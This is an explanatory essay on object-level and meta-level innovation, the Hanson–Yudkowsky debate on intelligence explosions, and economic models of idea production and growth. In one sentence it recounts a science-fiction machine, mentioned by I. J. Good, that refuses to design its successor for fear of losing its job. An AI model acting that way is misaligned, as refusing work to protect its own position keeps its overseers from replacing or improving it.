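# Object-Level and Meta-Level Innovation, and Which Improvements Raise Growth Rates

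## Improving a thing and improving how things get improved

Most innovations, such as a stronger glue, a lighter bicycle frame, or a thicker winter coat on a fox, improve a product or the solution to a problem. Writers on technology and artificial intelligence (AI) call these object-level innovations. A smaller number, which they call meta-level innovations, improve the process that finds and makes such improvements.

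The distinction matters for growth forecasts because a better product provides a one-time gain, while a better way of finding improvements could provide a gain every year from then on. Growth economists and AI forecasters have both tried to determine whether it does.

An improving process here is anything that produces variants, keeps the better ones and builds on them. Natural selection is the oldest example. Genes mutate, animals reproduce, and the better-adapted ones leave more offspring. AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008) uses this example to distinguish the two levels, placing cats and butterflies at the object level and the workings of selection at the meta level. The meta level need not be more complex, since a cat's anatomy is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction that produced it.

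Evolution can produce a better amoeba without changing how evolution works. In a later post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky wrote that sex, by contrast, changed the structure of selection itself, because organisms now recombined their genes and mated before they reproduced. Every later species with two parents evolved through this changed process.

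A workshop that makes chairs is an improving process too, if its owner tries out materials and keeps the ones that work. A new glue or a quicker way of assembling the chair is an object-level innovation, because it changes how the workshop makes chairs but not how it finds improvements. A better method of testing glues is a meta-level innovation. In a research laboratory, a new drug is an object-level innovation, and a more reliable way of running drug trials is a meta-level one. Yudkowsky counts science as a whole, with its rule of testing ideas by experiment, as a meta-level innovation.

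A process of improvement usually has a part that its own results don't change, called its protected level. Yudkowsky's example is the human brain. Science has changed what people know and to some degree how they reason, but scientists still think with the same prefrontal cortex that the first farmers had. Discovering Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, did not make its discoverer reason by it.

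The economist Robin Hanson defines meta-level innovation slightly differently. On his blog Overcoming Bias, in June 2008, he described meta-innovations as those "that changed how fast other innovations accumulated". In a 2022 post, *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he located them in the processes by which people try new things and spread the better versions. Spreading belongs in the definition because a new glue does little for a trade if only one workshop knows about it. But the 2008 wording defines meta-innovations by their effect, which makes it true by definition that they change the rate of innovation. Yudkowsky's version defines them by what they alter, and only a definition of that kind leaves open the question of how they affect growth.

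### Levels, rates and the shapes of growth

A level is an amount at a given time, such as the workshop's output of 100 chairs a week. A growth rate is the percentage by which that amount rises in a year. An innovation has a level effect when it causes a lasting rise in the level, after which growth returns to its old rate. It has a growth effect when it causes a lasting rise in the growth rate. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, steady growth is a straight line. A level effect shifts the line up without changing its slope, and a growth effect makes the line steeper.

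Level effects and growth effects are easy to confuse while they are under way, because growth is also faster while a level is rising. The standard example comes from the Solow model, in which an economy saves part of its output and turns it into machines and buildings. If households begin to save more, the stock of machines and buildings grows, and output grows with it. But a larger stock needs more replacement each year, and eventually replacement absorbs all the extra saving. The summary in Gregory Mankiw's textbook calls this a level effect, because growth is rapid for a period and then slows as the economy settles at a higher level of output.

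Growth can also take different shapes, and four of them matter for what follows. Each row of the table starts from 1.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Singular | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | no finite value |

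Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so its growth rate falls. Going from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100%, while going from 5 to 6 is a rise of 20%. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its rate stays constant. A quantity that doubles every year, for example, always grows at 100%. Exponential growth can also be slow, though people often use "exponential" for anything fast. An economy that grows by 2% a year is growing exponentially and takes 35 years to double.

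In the third row the growth rate itself climbs, from 100% in the first year to 200% in the second and 300% in the third. The numbers become enormous, yet there is a finite one for every year, however far the row runs. The last row has no such future. It follows the formula 6/(6 − t), where t is the number of years elapsed, and at year 6 the formula divides by zero. Growth that, in a model, reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular. (It is a special case of faster-than-exponential growth.)

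The pattern in the singular row comes from how the speed of growth depends on size. If x is the amount, dx/dt is the speed at which it rises. In exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, with k a constant, so doubling the amount doubles the speed and leaves the percentage growth rate unchanged. In the singular row, dx/dt = x²/6, so doubling the amount quadruples the speed and doubles the percentage rate.

The singular row is also the lowest in the table for most of its length. At year 4 it is 3, below even the linear row, and at year 5 the two are equal. A quantity's current size and its growth rate so far are poor guides to the shape of its growth curve.

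### A workshop with two inventions

Suppose the chair workshop improves by 2% a year through many small changes, and its owner can have one of two inventions. The first is a better glue, which raises output by 10% at once and does nothing else. The second is a better way of testing glues and other materials, which adds nothing at first but raises yearly improvement from 2% to 3%. If output starts at 100, the three possible histories are as follows.

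| Years from the start | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither invention | 100 | 110 | 122 | 149 | 200 |
| Better glue | 110 | 121 | 134 | 163 | 220 |
| Better testing | 100 | 116 | 134 | 181 | 281 |

The workshop with the better glue permanently stays exactly 10% ahead of the workshop with neither invention, which is a level effect. The workshop with better testing starts behind the glue workshop, but gains about 1% a year on it and passes it after a little under ten years. After 35 years, output is 2.2 times its original level with the glue and 2.8 times with the testing method, and the gap keeps widening. An owner who planned to sell within five years would do better with the glue.

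All of this assumes that the 3% lasts, but it might not. The new method might quickly find the good glues that the old one had missed, after which the remaining ones would be as hard to find as ever. If the workshop improves by 3% a year for ten years and then falls back to 2%, its output after 35 years is 220, the same as with the glue. In that case the meta-level innovation has only a level effect, like the object-level one.

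Better glues might instead raise the growth rate, by leading to better testing equipment, which helps find better glues, and so on. If that loop added a tenth of a percentage point to the rate every year, the workshop would improve by 3.0% in the first year, 3.1% in the second and 6.4% in the thirty-fifth. Its output would then be about five times what it was at the start.

The same invention therefore leads to 2.2, 2.8 or 5 times the original output, depending on what happens to the growth rate afterwards. The early figures would not show which case applies. For the first ten years, output is the same whether the 3% growth later fades or lasts. It reaches 134 in both cases and 140 if growth accelerates, a gap that a few good seasons could explain. To tell which case the workshop is in, one needs to know whether improvements get harder to find as they accumulate (economists write this as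 an equation for the production of ideas) and whether the workshop's products help to improve its methods.

### Why forecasters of AI took up the question

In AI, the thing being improved can also design improvements. The British statistician I. J. Good argued from this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

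B. V. Bowden had objected on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual method of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine of average human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent one could be built for double the cost. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

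The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity* (2010). A machine more intelligent than any human will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The next machine can do the same, and if every machine does what it is capable of, each generation will be more intelligent than the last.

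That conclusion implies that intelligence rises, but doesn't specify how much each generation adds or how long it takes to build. Good's premises therefore allow both sustained exponential growth and growth that levels off. Let the first machine's intelligence be 1, on the generous assumption that a single number can measure it. If every generation is 10% better and takes a year to build, intelligence grows exponentially at 10% a year, which is fast but hardly an explosion. If instead the first gain is 0.5 and each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and never reaches 2, even though every machine builds a better one.

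A third possibility is that each generation takes less time than the last. Chalmers calls this the speed explosion and credits the argument for it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in 1985. He distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion because either could happen without the other. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of a computer, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so in this model infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time, which is singular growth. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process before infinity, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical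 limit.

In a note to his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever happened before in any science, not infinitely fast. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and guessed that ultraintelligent machines would arrive in 1978. In 1965, as Chalmers notes, he expected one by 2000. Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against Good's sense of timing but is not evidence about how such a machine would affect the pace of improvement.

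The terms "object level" and "meta level" entered this discussion in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. They exchanged a few posts in June and a much longer series late in the year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the collection in 2013. Hanson estimated the effect of the next great meta-level innovation from the growth rates that earlier ones had brought. Yudkowsky held that those rates could not predict the effect of an AI able to rewrite the part of itself that does the improving. They disagreed less about the general principle. Hanson accepted that, other things equal, "relatively meta innovations are probably stronger", but doubted that the link between how meta an innovation is and how strong it is was as tight as Yudkowsky believed.

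## Where the line between object level and meta level falls

Finding out whether meta-level innovations are the stronger kind requires first identifying them. A better glue is clearly an object-level innovation, and a better way of testing glues is clearly a meta-level one. A microscope, a patent law or a larger harvest is harder to classify, and writers who have sorted such cases have used three different tests, usually without saying which. The aim test classifies an innovation by its purpose, the structure test by what it changes in the process of improvement, and the speed test by whether it makes later improvements come faster.

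### What an innovation is for

Douglas Engelbart's *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2003) sorts an organisation's work into three activities according to their aim. A activity is the organisation's main business, B activity improves its ability to do A, and C activity improves its ability to do B. In the chair workshop, the people who cut and glue the wood are doing A. An owner who tries out new glues is doing B, and an owner who looks for a better way of testing glues is doing C.

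Spending on B makes A more productive, but eventually each further dollar adds less than the one before. Engelbart therefore proposed C, the work of improving B itself, which he described as "accelerating the rate of improvement". A gain in C would multiply the gains from B, and these would multiply the output of A. His examples were the US Department of Defense's relatively small investment in what became the Internet, and the industry groups in which competing companies shared what they knew about quality control.

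Returns to C could also fall, and then someone would have to improve C. *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, a guide from the Doug Engelbart Institute, avoids an endless series of levels by making C responsible for improving itself as well as B.

The letters refer to activities, and innovations are what those activities produce. In the workshop, B produces the object-level innovations and C the meta-level ones. In a medical laboratory, A produces the object-level innovations, because the guide counts discovering a cure as A, the everyday work of medical researchers. B produces the meta-level ones, such as a more reliable way of running drug trials. Whether an innovation is object-level or meta-level also depends on which process one is considering. A sharper microscope is an object-level innovation for the company that makes microscopes and a meta-level one for the biologist who uses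 them.

Economists have a similar idea. In *Economic Growth*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s, the economist Paul Romer compared ideas to recipes for turning cheap ingredients into something valuable. He suggested that the most important ideas may be meta-ideas, or "ideas about how to support the production and transmission of other ideas". His examples include patents and copyrights, which he credits to seventeenth-century Britain. He adds two from North America: the nineteenth-century agricultural extension service, which taught farmers new methods, and twentieth-century competitive research grants judged by other scientists. A patent gives an inventor a reason to look for a recipe, and the extension service gets existing recipes to more farms, but none of these examples contains a recipe itself.

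The aim test is useful to funders. Romer points out that everyone can use an idea at the same time, so its inventor collects only a small part of the benefit. For example, the price of a million transistors of computer memory fell from a thousand dollars to less than a hundred, and Romer remarked that he had done nothing to deserve the saving. The problem should be worse for meta-ideas, because their benefits come through other people's ideas. Engelbart thought C activity was particularly suitable for governments and industry groups because competitors can share its results.

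However, the aim test has two weaknesses as a way of classifying innovations. The first is that the same improvement can serve every level. Engelbart and Engelbart (1991), in *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century*, advised organisations to work on abilities that A, B and C all need, such as spotting problems, planning solutions and learning from the results. They proposed a system of linked documents shared across an organisation. In the workshop, such a system would be on all three levels, because it would help the person taking orders, the person testing glues and the person redesigning the tests.

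The aim test's other weakness is in biology, because natural selection has no aims. The nearest substitute for an aim is the advantage that caused a trait to spread. Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson, explains why that advantage is always at the object level. A change that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations dies out unless it also helps its bearers within the next two or so. Biologists therefore can't explain the origin of sex by saying that it made evolution faster. The aim test would classify every biological innovation as object-level, including sex, which Yudkowsky calls the archetype of a meta-level innovation.

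### What it changes in the process

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* uses "optimisation" to mean any process that finds rare good designs among a vast number of possible ones. The structure is whatever finds these designs, as opposed to the designs themselves. Yudkowsky was using the structure test, which sex passes because it changed the cycle of selection itself.

Yudkowsky compares the protected level of such a process to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs without being altered by them. Adaptations build on one another, as when legs make longer legs and hooves possible, but these changes happen in the genes, and selection keeps working by the same rules. He also describes a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs". The jumper may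 reach good islands faster and faster, but only because the islands are improving.

What counts as protected depends on the process too. The human brain is an object-level product of natural selection, and it is also the protected level of science. (Yudkowsky expects an AI that can rewrite itself to have no protected level that does the optimising, a claim that needs separate treatment.)

The economist Zvi Griliches drew a similar line fifty years earlier in his doctoral dissertation, *Hybrid Corn* (1957), where he asked why farmers in some American states had adopted hybrid corn so much later than farmers in others. To produce a hybrid, breeders first fertilise corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and throw out the poor lines. The surviving lines are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated ones restores the vigour, and some of the crosses are much better than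 ordinary corn.

The botanist G. H. Shull suggested this in 1908, but the hybrid seed had to grow on the weak parent plants, which made it scarce and expensive. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed crossing two hybrids with each other. The farmers' seed could then grow on vigorous plants, which made hybrid corn practical.

Breeders still had to develop suitable hybrids separately for each area. In Iowa, hybrids went from 6% of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Griliches concluded that hybrid corn was "an invention of a method of inventing" rather than a single invention that farmers everywhere could adopt. Each hybrid was an object-level innovation, and the method of producing hybrids was a meta-level one.

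Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, estimated that hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, with little variation between areas. That figure measures the advantage of the hybrids themselves. Measuring the breeding method's effect on growth would require estimating how much faster yields rose, as breeders replaced each hybrid with a better one, than they would have risen otherwise. Although his phrase "the invention of a method of inventing" has since become a standard label for innovations with unusually large effects on growth, Griliches studied the spread of a product. In his dissertation and an article of the same title in *Econometrica* (1957), he fitted S-shaped curves to the share of land that farmers planted with hybrids, and compared when adoption began, how quickly it went and at what share it levelled off.

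*The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* (Evenson and Kislev, 2005) extends Griliches's approach to the modern crop varieties that breeders developed for poorer countries. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) applies the phrase to deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. Its example is Atomwise, a company that trained a network to predict which molecules will have a biological effect, so that chemists could choose better drug candidates.

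Cockburn and colleagues use a strict version of the structure test. They distinguish between making existing research cheaper and changing its "playbook", meaning the approach researchers take and the problems they think they can solve. Hybrid corn changed the playbook for breeders, who had mainly tried to get better at self-fertilisation. A new material that makes one step of drug research cheaper leaves the playbook unchanged. A mouse genetically engineered for medical research changes it, but only in biomedicine. They argued that deep learning could change it in a very wide range of fields.

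For evidence, they sorted AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, symbolic systems (programs that follow rules written by people) and deep learning. After 2009, papers on deep learning shifted rapidly towards applications. This suggests that researchers had found many uses for deep learning, but it does not show whether their fields then advanced any faster.

Seven years later, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) uses "inventions in the method of invention" more broadly, for innovations that make research and development more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation. A material that made drug research cheaper would seem to qualify, although Cockburn and colleagues would leave it out. Baily and colleagues also say that such inventions bring a sustained rise in productivity growth,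 but a change in research methods doesn't guarantee that.

### What it does to later improvements

Hanson's 2008 definition of meta-innovations uses the speed test, which requires knowing what the speed of improvement depends on. In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky divides it into three factors, which he calls slope, resources, and efficiency. Slope is how many better options lie close to the present design and how much better they are. Resources are things like the number of animals in a population or the amount of computing power. Efficiency is how much searching a given amount of resources allows.

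An example that Romer used for another purpose illustrates resources, efficiency and slope. Suppose chemists want to test every mixture of four elements in simple proportions. There are about 330 billion such mixtures, so at 1,000 tests a day the job would take nearly a million years. A gain in resources, such as ten times as many laboratories, would cut this to about 90,000 years. A gain in efficiency, such as a theory that ruled out 99 of every 100 mixtures beforehand, would cut the original time to about 9,000 years with the same laboratories. The slope is how many useful mixtures there are and how useful they are. If a chemist discovers that one mixture is a superconductor, and similar mixtures turn out to be better superconductors, the slope is steep.

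Changing the structure of a process mostly changes its efficiency. Object-level innovations can affect the other two factors, and so can speed up improvement without changing the process. Yudkowsky himself writes that if every new gene or piece of knowledge creates more opportunities for good improvements, progress can accelerate exponentially "without anything meta".

Some of the technologies that do this are what economists call general purpose technologies, which are widely used, keep improving and lead to further innovations in the fields that adopt them. Cockburn and colleagues give the example of the electric motor, which transformed manufacturing, farming, shops and house building. A factory owner with electric motors can lay out the machines in new ways, and each layout gives the owner ideas for others, but the owner looks for improvements in the same way as before. Baily and colleagues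 treat general purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention as separate kinds of innovation, and say that both have long-lasting effects on growth. If they are right, a lasting effect on growth does not show that an innovation is meta-level.

Resources work differently, as in Yudkowsky's example of an adaptation that lets animals get more food from the same land. The land then supports a larger population, which carries more mutations, so a useful one appears sooner. He guessed that the speed of evolution would rise with the logarithm of the population, but admitted that he had not done the mathematics.

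A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that the benefits of helpful mutations average 1 and follow an exponential distribution, in which larger benefits are steadily rarer, and that only the best mutation in each generation spreads. The best of ten mutations then has an expected benefit of 2.9, the best of a hundred 5.2, and the best of a thousand 7.5. Each tenfold increase adds about 2.3, so a population that grows a hundredfold, from ten helpful mutations per generation to a thousand, evolves only about 2.6 times as fast. Once the population is large enough to try every available mutation in every generation, adding more animals doesn't speed up evolution at all.

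Yudkowsky limited the logarithm to one mode of evolution, and in other searches, adding searchers may help much more or much less. A better body also doesn't always mean a larger population. Wolves that hunt better may eat so many deer that the land supports fewer wolves. The speed test therefore gives an answer only for a particular innovation in particular surroundings, while the structure test often needs only a description of how the innovation works.

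### Eight cases

The table applies the three tests to eight innovations. The last column gives expectations based on how each innovation works, not evidence of whether growth actually sped up afterwards.

| Innovation | What it is for | What it changes in the process | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | Object level: finding food, avoiding predators | Nothing | Perhaps faster, if sight makes new ways of life possible |
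| Cell | Object level: keeping useful chemicals together | Disputed: same cycle, but the genes in a cell now share one fate | Faster |
| DNA | Object level: storing genes reliably | More accurate copying | Faster, and able to go further |
| Sex | Object level: an early advantage, perhaps against parasites | Adds mating and the recombination of genes | Faster |
| Writing | Object level at first: keeping accounts | Discoveries outlast the people who made them | Faster |
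| Microscope | Meta level: research | Researchers can observe more | Faster where small things matter |
| Computer | Both: business and research | Analysis, where researchers use it | Faster where researchers use it |
| Larger population | Object level: a result of more food | Nothing but the number of searchers | Faster, though often less than in proportion |

The microscope is the only clear case of a meta-level innovation by all three tests, and even its classification depends on how people use the lenses. Cockburn and colleagues point out that lenses were valuable in spectacles as well as in microscopes and telescopes. Microscopes and telescopes opened up new fields of research, while spectacles help people to see their work, which might put them at the object level. But spectacles must also have sped up research a little, because an ageing scholar who can read again is an extra searcher.

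Computers also have no single level, and the result of the structure test depends on how much of their use goes into research. When Engelbart started work at the forerunner of NASA in the late 1940s, "computers" were a room full of women who processed wind-tunnel data on desk calculators. An electronic machine that took over their job changed a step in aeronautical research. The same kind of machine doesn't change how anyone finds improvements when it prints telephone bills, which is Engelbart's example of automation.

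Writing changes how a society keeps what it has learned. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that a cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned is lost when it dies. Language and writing let people pass on skills and build on them. Yudkowsky counts writing as a meta-level invention, though the earliest Mesopotamian tablets mostly record goods such as grain and livestock, and the clerks who wrote them were probably not trying to speed up science.

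Yudkowsky became less sure that cells are a meta-level innovation. In the earlier essay he listed cells, along with DNA and sex, as exceptions to the rule that genes don't improve natural selection, but *Life's Story Continues* calls the status of cells "a matter of taste". A cell's boundary forces the genes inside it to survive or die together, so a gene that makes a useful chemical keeps the benefit instead of sharing it with everything nearby. But cells still mutate, reproduce and face selection as their predecessors did. Yudkowsky's only firm advice is that anyone who counts sex as meta-level should count cells as well.

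A reader of the post objected that a cell's boundary also speeds up chemical reactions by keeping molecules from drifting apart, and that if cells spread for that reason, they sound more like an object-level innovation. Someone replied that stopping the drift was probably the immediate advantage, but that cells sped up evolution because they solved a conflict between selfish and cooperating genes. Both could be right about the biology and still disagree about the label, because the reader classified cells by their immediate advantage and the person replying classified them by their later effect on evolution.

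DNA is harder to classify. Yudkowsky says that before DNA, a molecule's shape had to suit both its function and the copying process. DNA separated the two, which made a huge range of new designs possible. He considered counting anything that changes the available options so drastically as meta-level, then remarked that "our abstractions are already breaking down". That rule would conflict with how he classifies animals made of many specialised cells. He says they also opened up a huge range of designs, but he keeps them at the object level because they did not particularly change how evolution works.

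A better argument for DNA is that it carries information more accurately, which lets a species store more without losing it to copying errors. This changes the process itself, so it passes the structure test without any special ruling. But part of its effect is to raise the limit on how far evolution can go, rather than its speed, and either can increase without the other.

### The test that growth forecasts need

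A larger population is the simplest case in the table and the most important one for growth. It makes improvements come faster, even though nobody set out to improve the search and the search works as it did before. Yudkowsky describes this as an object-level innovation that "hits back" to the meta level. A forecaster who looked only at aims or at changes in method would leave out population, along with the electric motor and every other product that indirectly speeds up improvement.

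A growth forecast therefore needs the speed test. But using that test to define the meta level is circular, as in Hanson's 2008 wording, and the structure test is a better way to decide what counts as meta-level. Under the structure test, an innovation is meta-level if it changes how people, or natural selection, find, test, keep or spread improvements. How much it speeds up improvement is an empirical question, as it is for object-level innovations.

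Hanson and Yudkowsky partly talked past each other on this point. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), Hanson took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by their effect on growth. New optimising processes, such as human culture or a full AI, came first. Changes to an existing process, such as sex and writing, came second, and object-level innovations that open the way for others came last. Hanson agreed that innovations could be classified this way, but doubted that an innovation's class was much guide to its strength. Yudkowsky later denied that his view was so simple. He wrote that object-level innovations range from small to huge, and that a huge one need not look "the least bit meta".

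If both of them accept this, then to judge how much an innovation matters for growth, one has to know its level and how long the extra speed lasts. In the chair workshop, better testing had a growth effect only if the good glues did not run out. A larger population speeds up the search as long as useful mutations remain that a smaller one would be slow to find. Economists handle such questions with an equation in which the flow of new ideas depends on how much research people do, how productive that research is, and how much earlier ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. These three factors correspond roughly to Yudkowsky's resources, efficiency and slope.

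## When better research raises growth for good and when it only raises the level

Economists usually write the production of new ideas as

dA/dt = θ L^λ A^φ

A is the technology stock, meaning everything people know about making things, and dA/dt is how fast it grows. In the chair workshop, A could be the number of chairs a worker can make in a day with the best known methods.

L is research effort, such as the number of people looking for improvements. If its exponent λ (lambda) is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is 0.5, they find only about 1.4 times as many, perhaps because some of them unknowingly work on the same problem.

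θ (theta) is research productivity, the multiplier that turns effort into ideas. It depends on researchers' methods and instruments, so a better way of testing glues raises θ. In this equation a meta-level innovation is a rise in θ, and an object-level innovation is an addition to A.

A also appears on the right-hand side, because old ideas affect the search for new ones. They can help by giving researchers tools and results to build on, or hinder because the easy discoveries have already been made. The spillover exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect. Doubling the stock of ideas doubles the flow of new ones if φ is 1, raises it by about 41% if φ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if φ is 0, and halves it if φ is −1.

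Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ L^λ A^(φ−1)

Doubling θ doubles this growth rate immediately, whatever φ is. If the workshop was improving by 2% a year, it now improves by 4%. But A then grows faster, and the effect of a larger A on the growth rate depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1.

### Romer's model, with φ equal to 1

If φ is 1, A disappears from the right-hand side and the growth rate is θL^λ. A meta-level innovation that doubles θ then has a growth effect, because it permanently doubles the growth rate. If growth rises from 2% to 4%, the technology stock after 35 years is about twice as large as it would have been.

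*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) uses this version of the equation and also sets λ equal to 1. Technology in the model is a collection of designs for machines and other equipment. A firm pays for a new design because a patent lets it charge for the product, but other inventors are free to learn from the patent. An engineer today with the same years of education as one a century ago gets more done because she can draw on all the designs created since then.

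Romer assumed that this advantage grows in exact proportion to the stock of designs (φ = 1). He wrote that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If the advantage grew more slowly, people would move out of research and into manufacturing, and growth would slow. He chose φ = 1 partly because it was convenient and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

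Romer's equation also implies that doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate for good, which economists call a scale effect. If this is right, a government could raise growth permanently by permanently subsidizing research. The prediction is easy to test because the number of researchers has changed a great deal.

### Jones's model, with φ below 1

Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the history of the industrialised countries contradicts the scale effect, because research had expanded enormously without a matching rise in growth. He proposed a version of Romer's model in which φ is below 1, so that each researcher adds a smaller percentage to the technology stock as the stock grows.

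Suppose research effort grows by n a year. L^λ then grows at λn, which pushes the growth rate of A up. At the same time A^(φ−1) shrinks at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A, which pushes it down. The two cancel when

long-run growth = λn/(1−φ)

If A grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than extra researchers can make up for, and growth slows. If A grows more slowly, the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty, and growth picks up.

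θ is not in the formula. Doubling it doubles the growth rate at first, but the faster growth uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back to the old rate. What remains is a higher level. On the long-run path, θL^λA^(φ−1) must equal the same growth rate as before, so if θ doubles, A^(1−φ) must double as well. A itself ends up 2^(1/(1−φ)) times as high as it would have been. A meta-level innovation has a level effect.

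If λ is 1, doubling θ has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. In Jones's model that number was going to double anyway, so the innovation only brings the same gains sooner. If research effort doubles every 16 years, the economy ends up 16 years ahead of its old path and stays that far ahead.

Object-level innovations also have a weaker effect when φ is below 1. Suppose someone gives the workshop a glue that raises A by 10%. With φ = 1, the workshop stays 10% ahead for good, as in the earlier example. With φ below 1, its next improvements are harder to find than they would have been, and its lead shrinks towards zero. So an isolated object-level innovation has a level effect if φ = 1 and no lasting effect if φ is below 1, while a meta-level innovation has a growth effect if φ = 1 and a level effect if φ is below 1. The meta-level innovation is stronger in both models, as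 Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed it probably was, but it changes the growth rate for good only in Romer's.

Long-run growth in Jones's model comes from growth in research effort, which ultimately depends on population as long as people do the research. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviewed several such models and found that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

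*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about θ with a more detailed model, which adds machinery, research spending and knowledge that goes out of date. In that model, more efficient research changes the level of output and the path towards it, but not the long-run growth rate.

They also found that growth does not always return smoothly to that rate. If old ideas hinder new ones strongly enough, a temporary surplus of knowledge can make discovery so difficult that new ideas no longer replace obsolete ones. The stock of knowledge then falls, discovery becomes easy again, and the economy overshoots in the other direction. They describe the parameter values behind their most complicated cycles as a stress test of the theory, not as estimates, so the result shows only that such cycles are possible.

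### Growth with φ above 1

If φ is above 1, A^(φ−1) rises as A grows, so growth speeds up even with a fixed number of researchers. Growth is then singular. In the last row of the first table of growth shapes, for example, φ = 2 and θL^λ = 1/6, and A reaches infinity in year 6. If research effort is fixed, doubling θ halves the time that remains, which in this example moves the date to year 3.

In this case, growth would eventually exceed every finite rate even without a meta-level innovation, so the innovation only makes this happen sooner.

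No real quantity can become infinite, so φ cannot stay above 1 forever. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the exponents in such equations need not be constant, and that growth that feeds on itself may later stop doing so. The three models are better read as descriptions of a particular period than as permanent laws.

### Why economists call φ = 1 a knife-edge

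Cunningham and colleagues call the boundary case "knife-edge", a common term in growth economics for a result that holds only if a parameter has one exact value. The table assumes fixed research effort and an initial growth rate of 2% a year.

| φ | What happens to the growth rate |
|---|---|
| −2.1 | Halves in 16 years |
| 0.5 | Halves in 100 years |
| 0.95 | Halves in 1,000 years |
| 1 | Stays at 2% |
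| 1.05 | Infinite in 1,000 years |
| 1.5 | Infinite in 100 years |

Only the row with φ = 1 has constant growth, and there is no obvious reason why φ should have that value. It summarises how much old ideas help people find new ones in fields as different as dentistry and shipbuilding, so a value of exactly 1 would be a remarkable coincidence.

But the table also limits the objection. With φ at 0.95, growth is still 1.8% after a century, and with φ at 1.05 it is 2.2%. Nobody could tell either from a constant 2% in real data. Romer defended his equation similarly, arguing that its implications for a technology stock far larger than today's hardly affect the question of what raises growth now. Jones's model also has a knife-edge, though a less visible one. It gives steady growth only if research effort grows exponentially for ever, which requires an exponent of exactly 1 in the population equation.

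The knife-edge criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust φ = 1 over thousands of years but not over a few decades, where rejecting it requires a rough estimate of φ.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) set out to measure this. They chose quantities whose improvement can be expressed as a percentage, such as computer chip density or corn yield, and divided the yearly growth by the amount of research behind it. They measured research as spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

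They call the result research productivity, but "growth per researcher" is a clearer name, since it measures the percentage growth that each researcher produces. With λ = 1, it equals θA^(φ−1) rather than θ, so it can fall while θ rises if ideas get harder to find faster than methods improve. In Romer's model, it is constant as long as θ is.

In the United States, growth per researcher fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. Growth here means growth in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Most of the fall reflects a 23-fold rise in research effort, or about 4.3% a year. Slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

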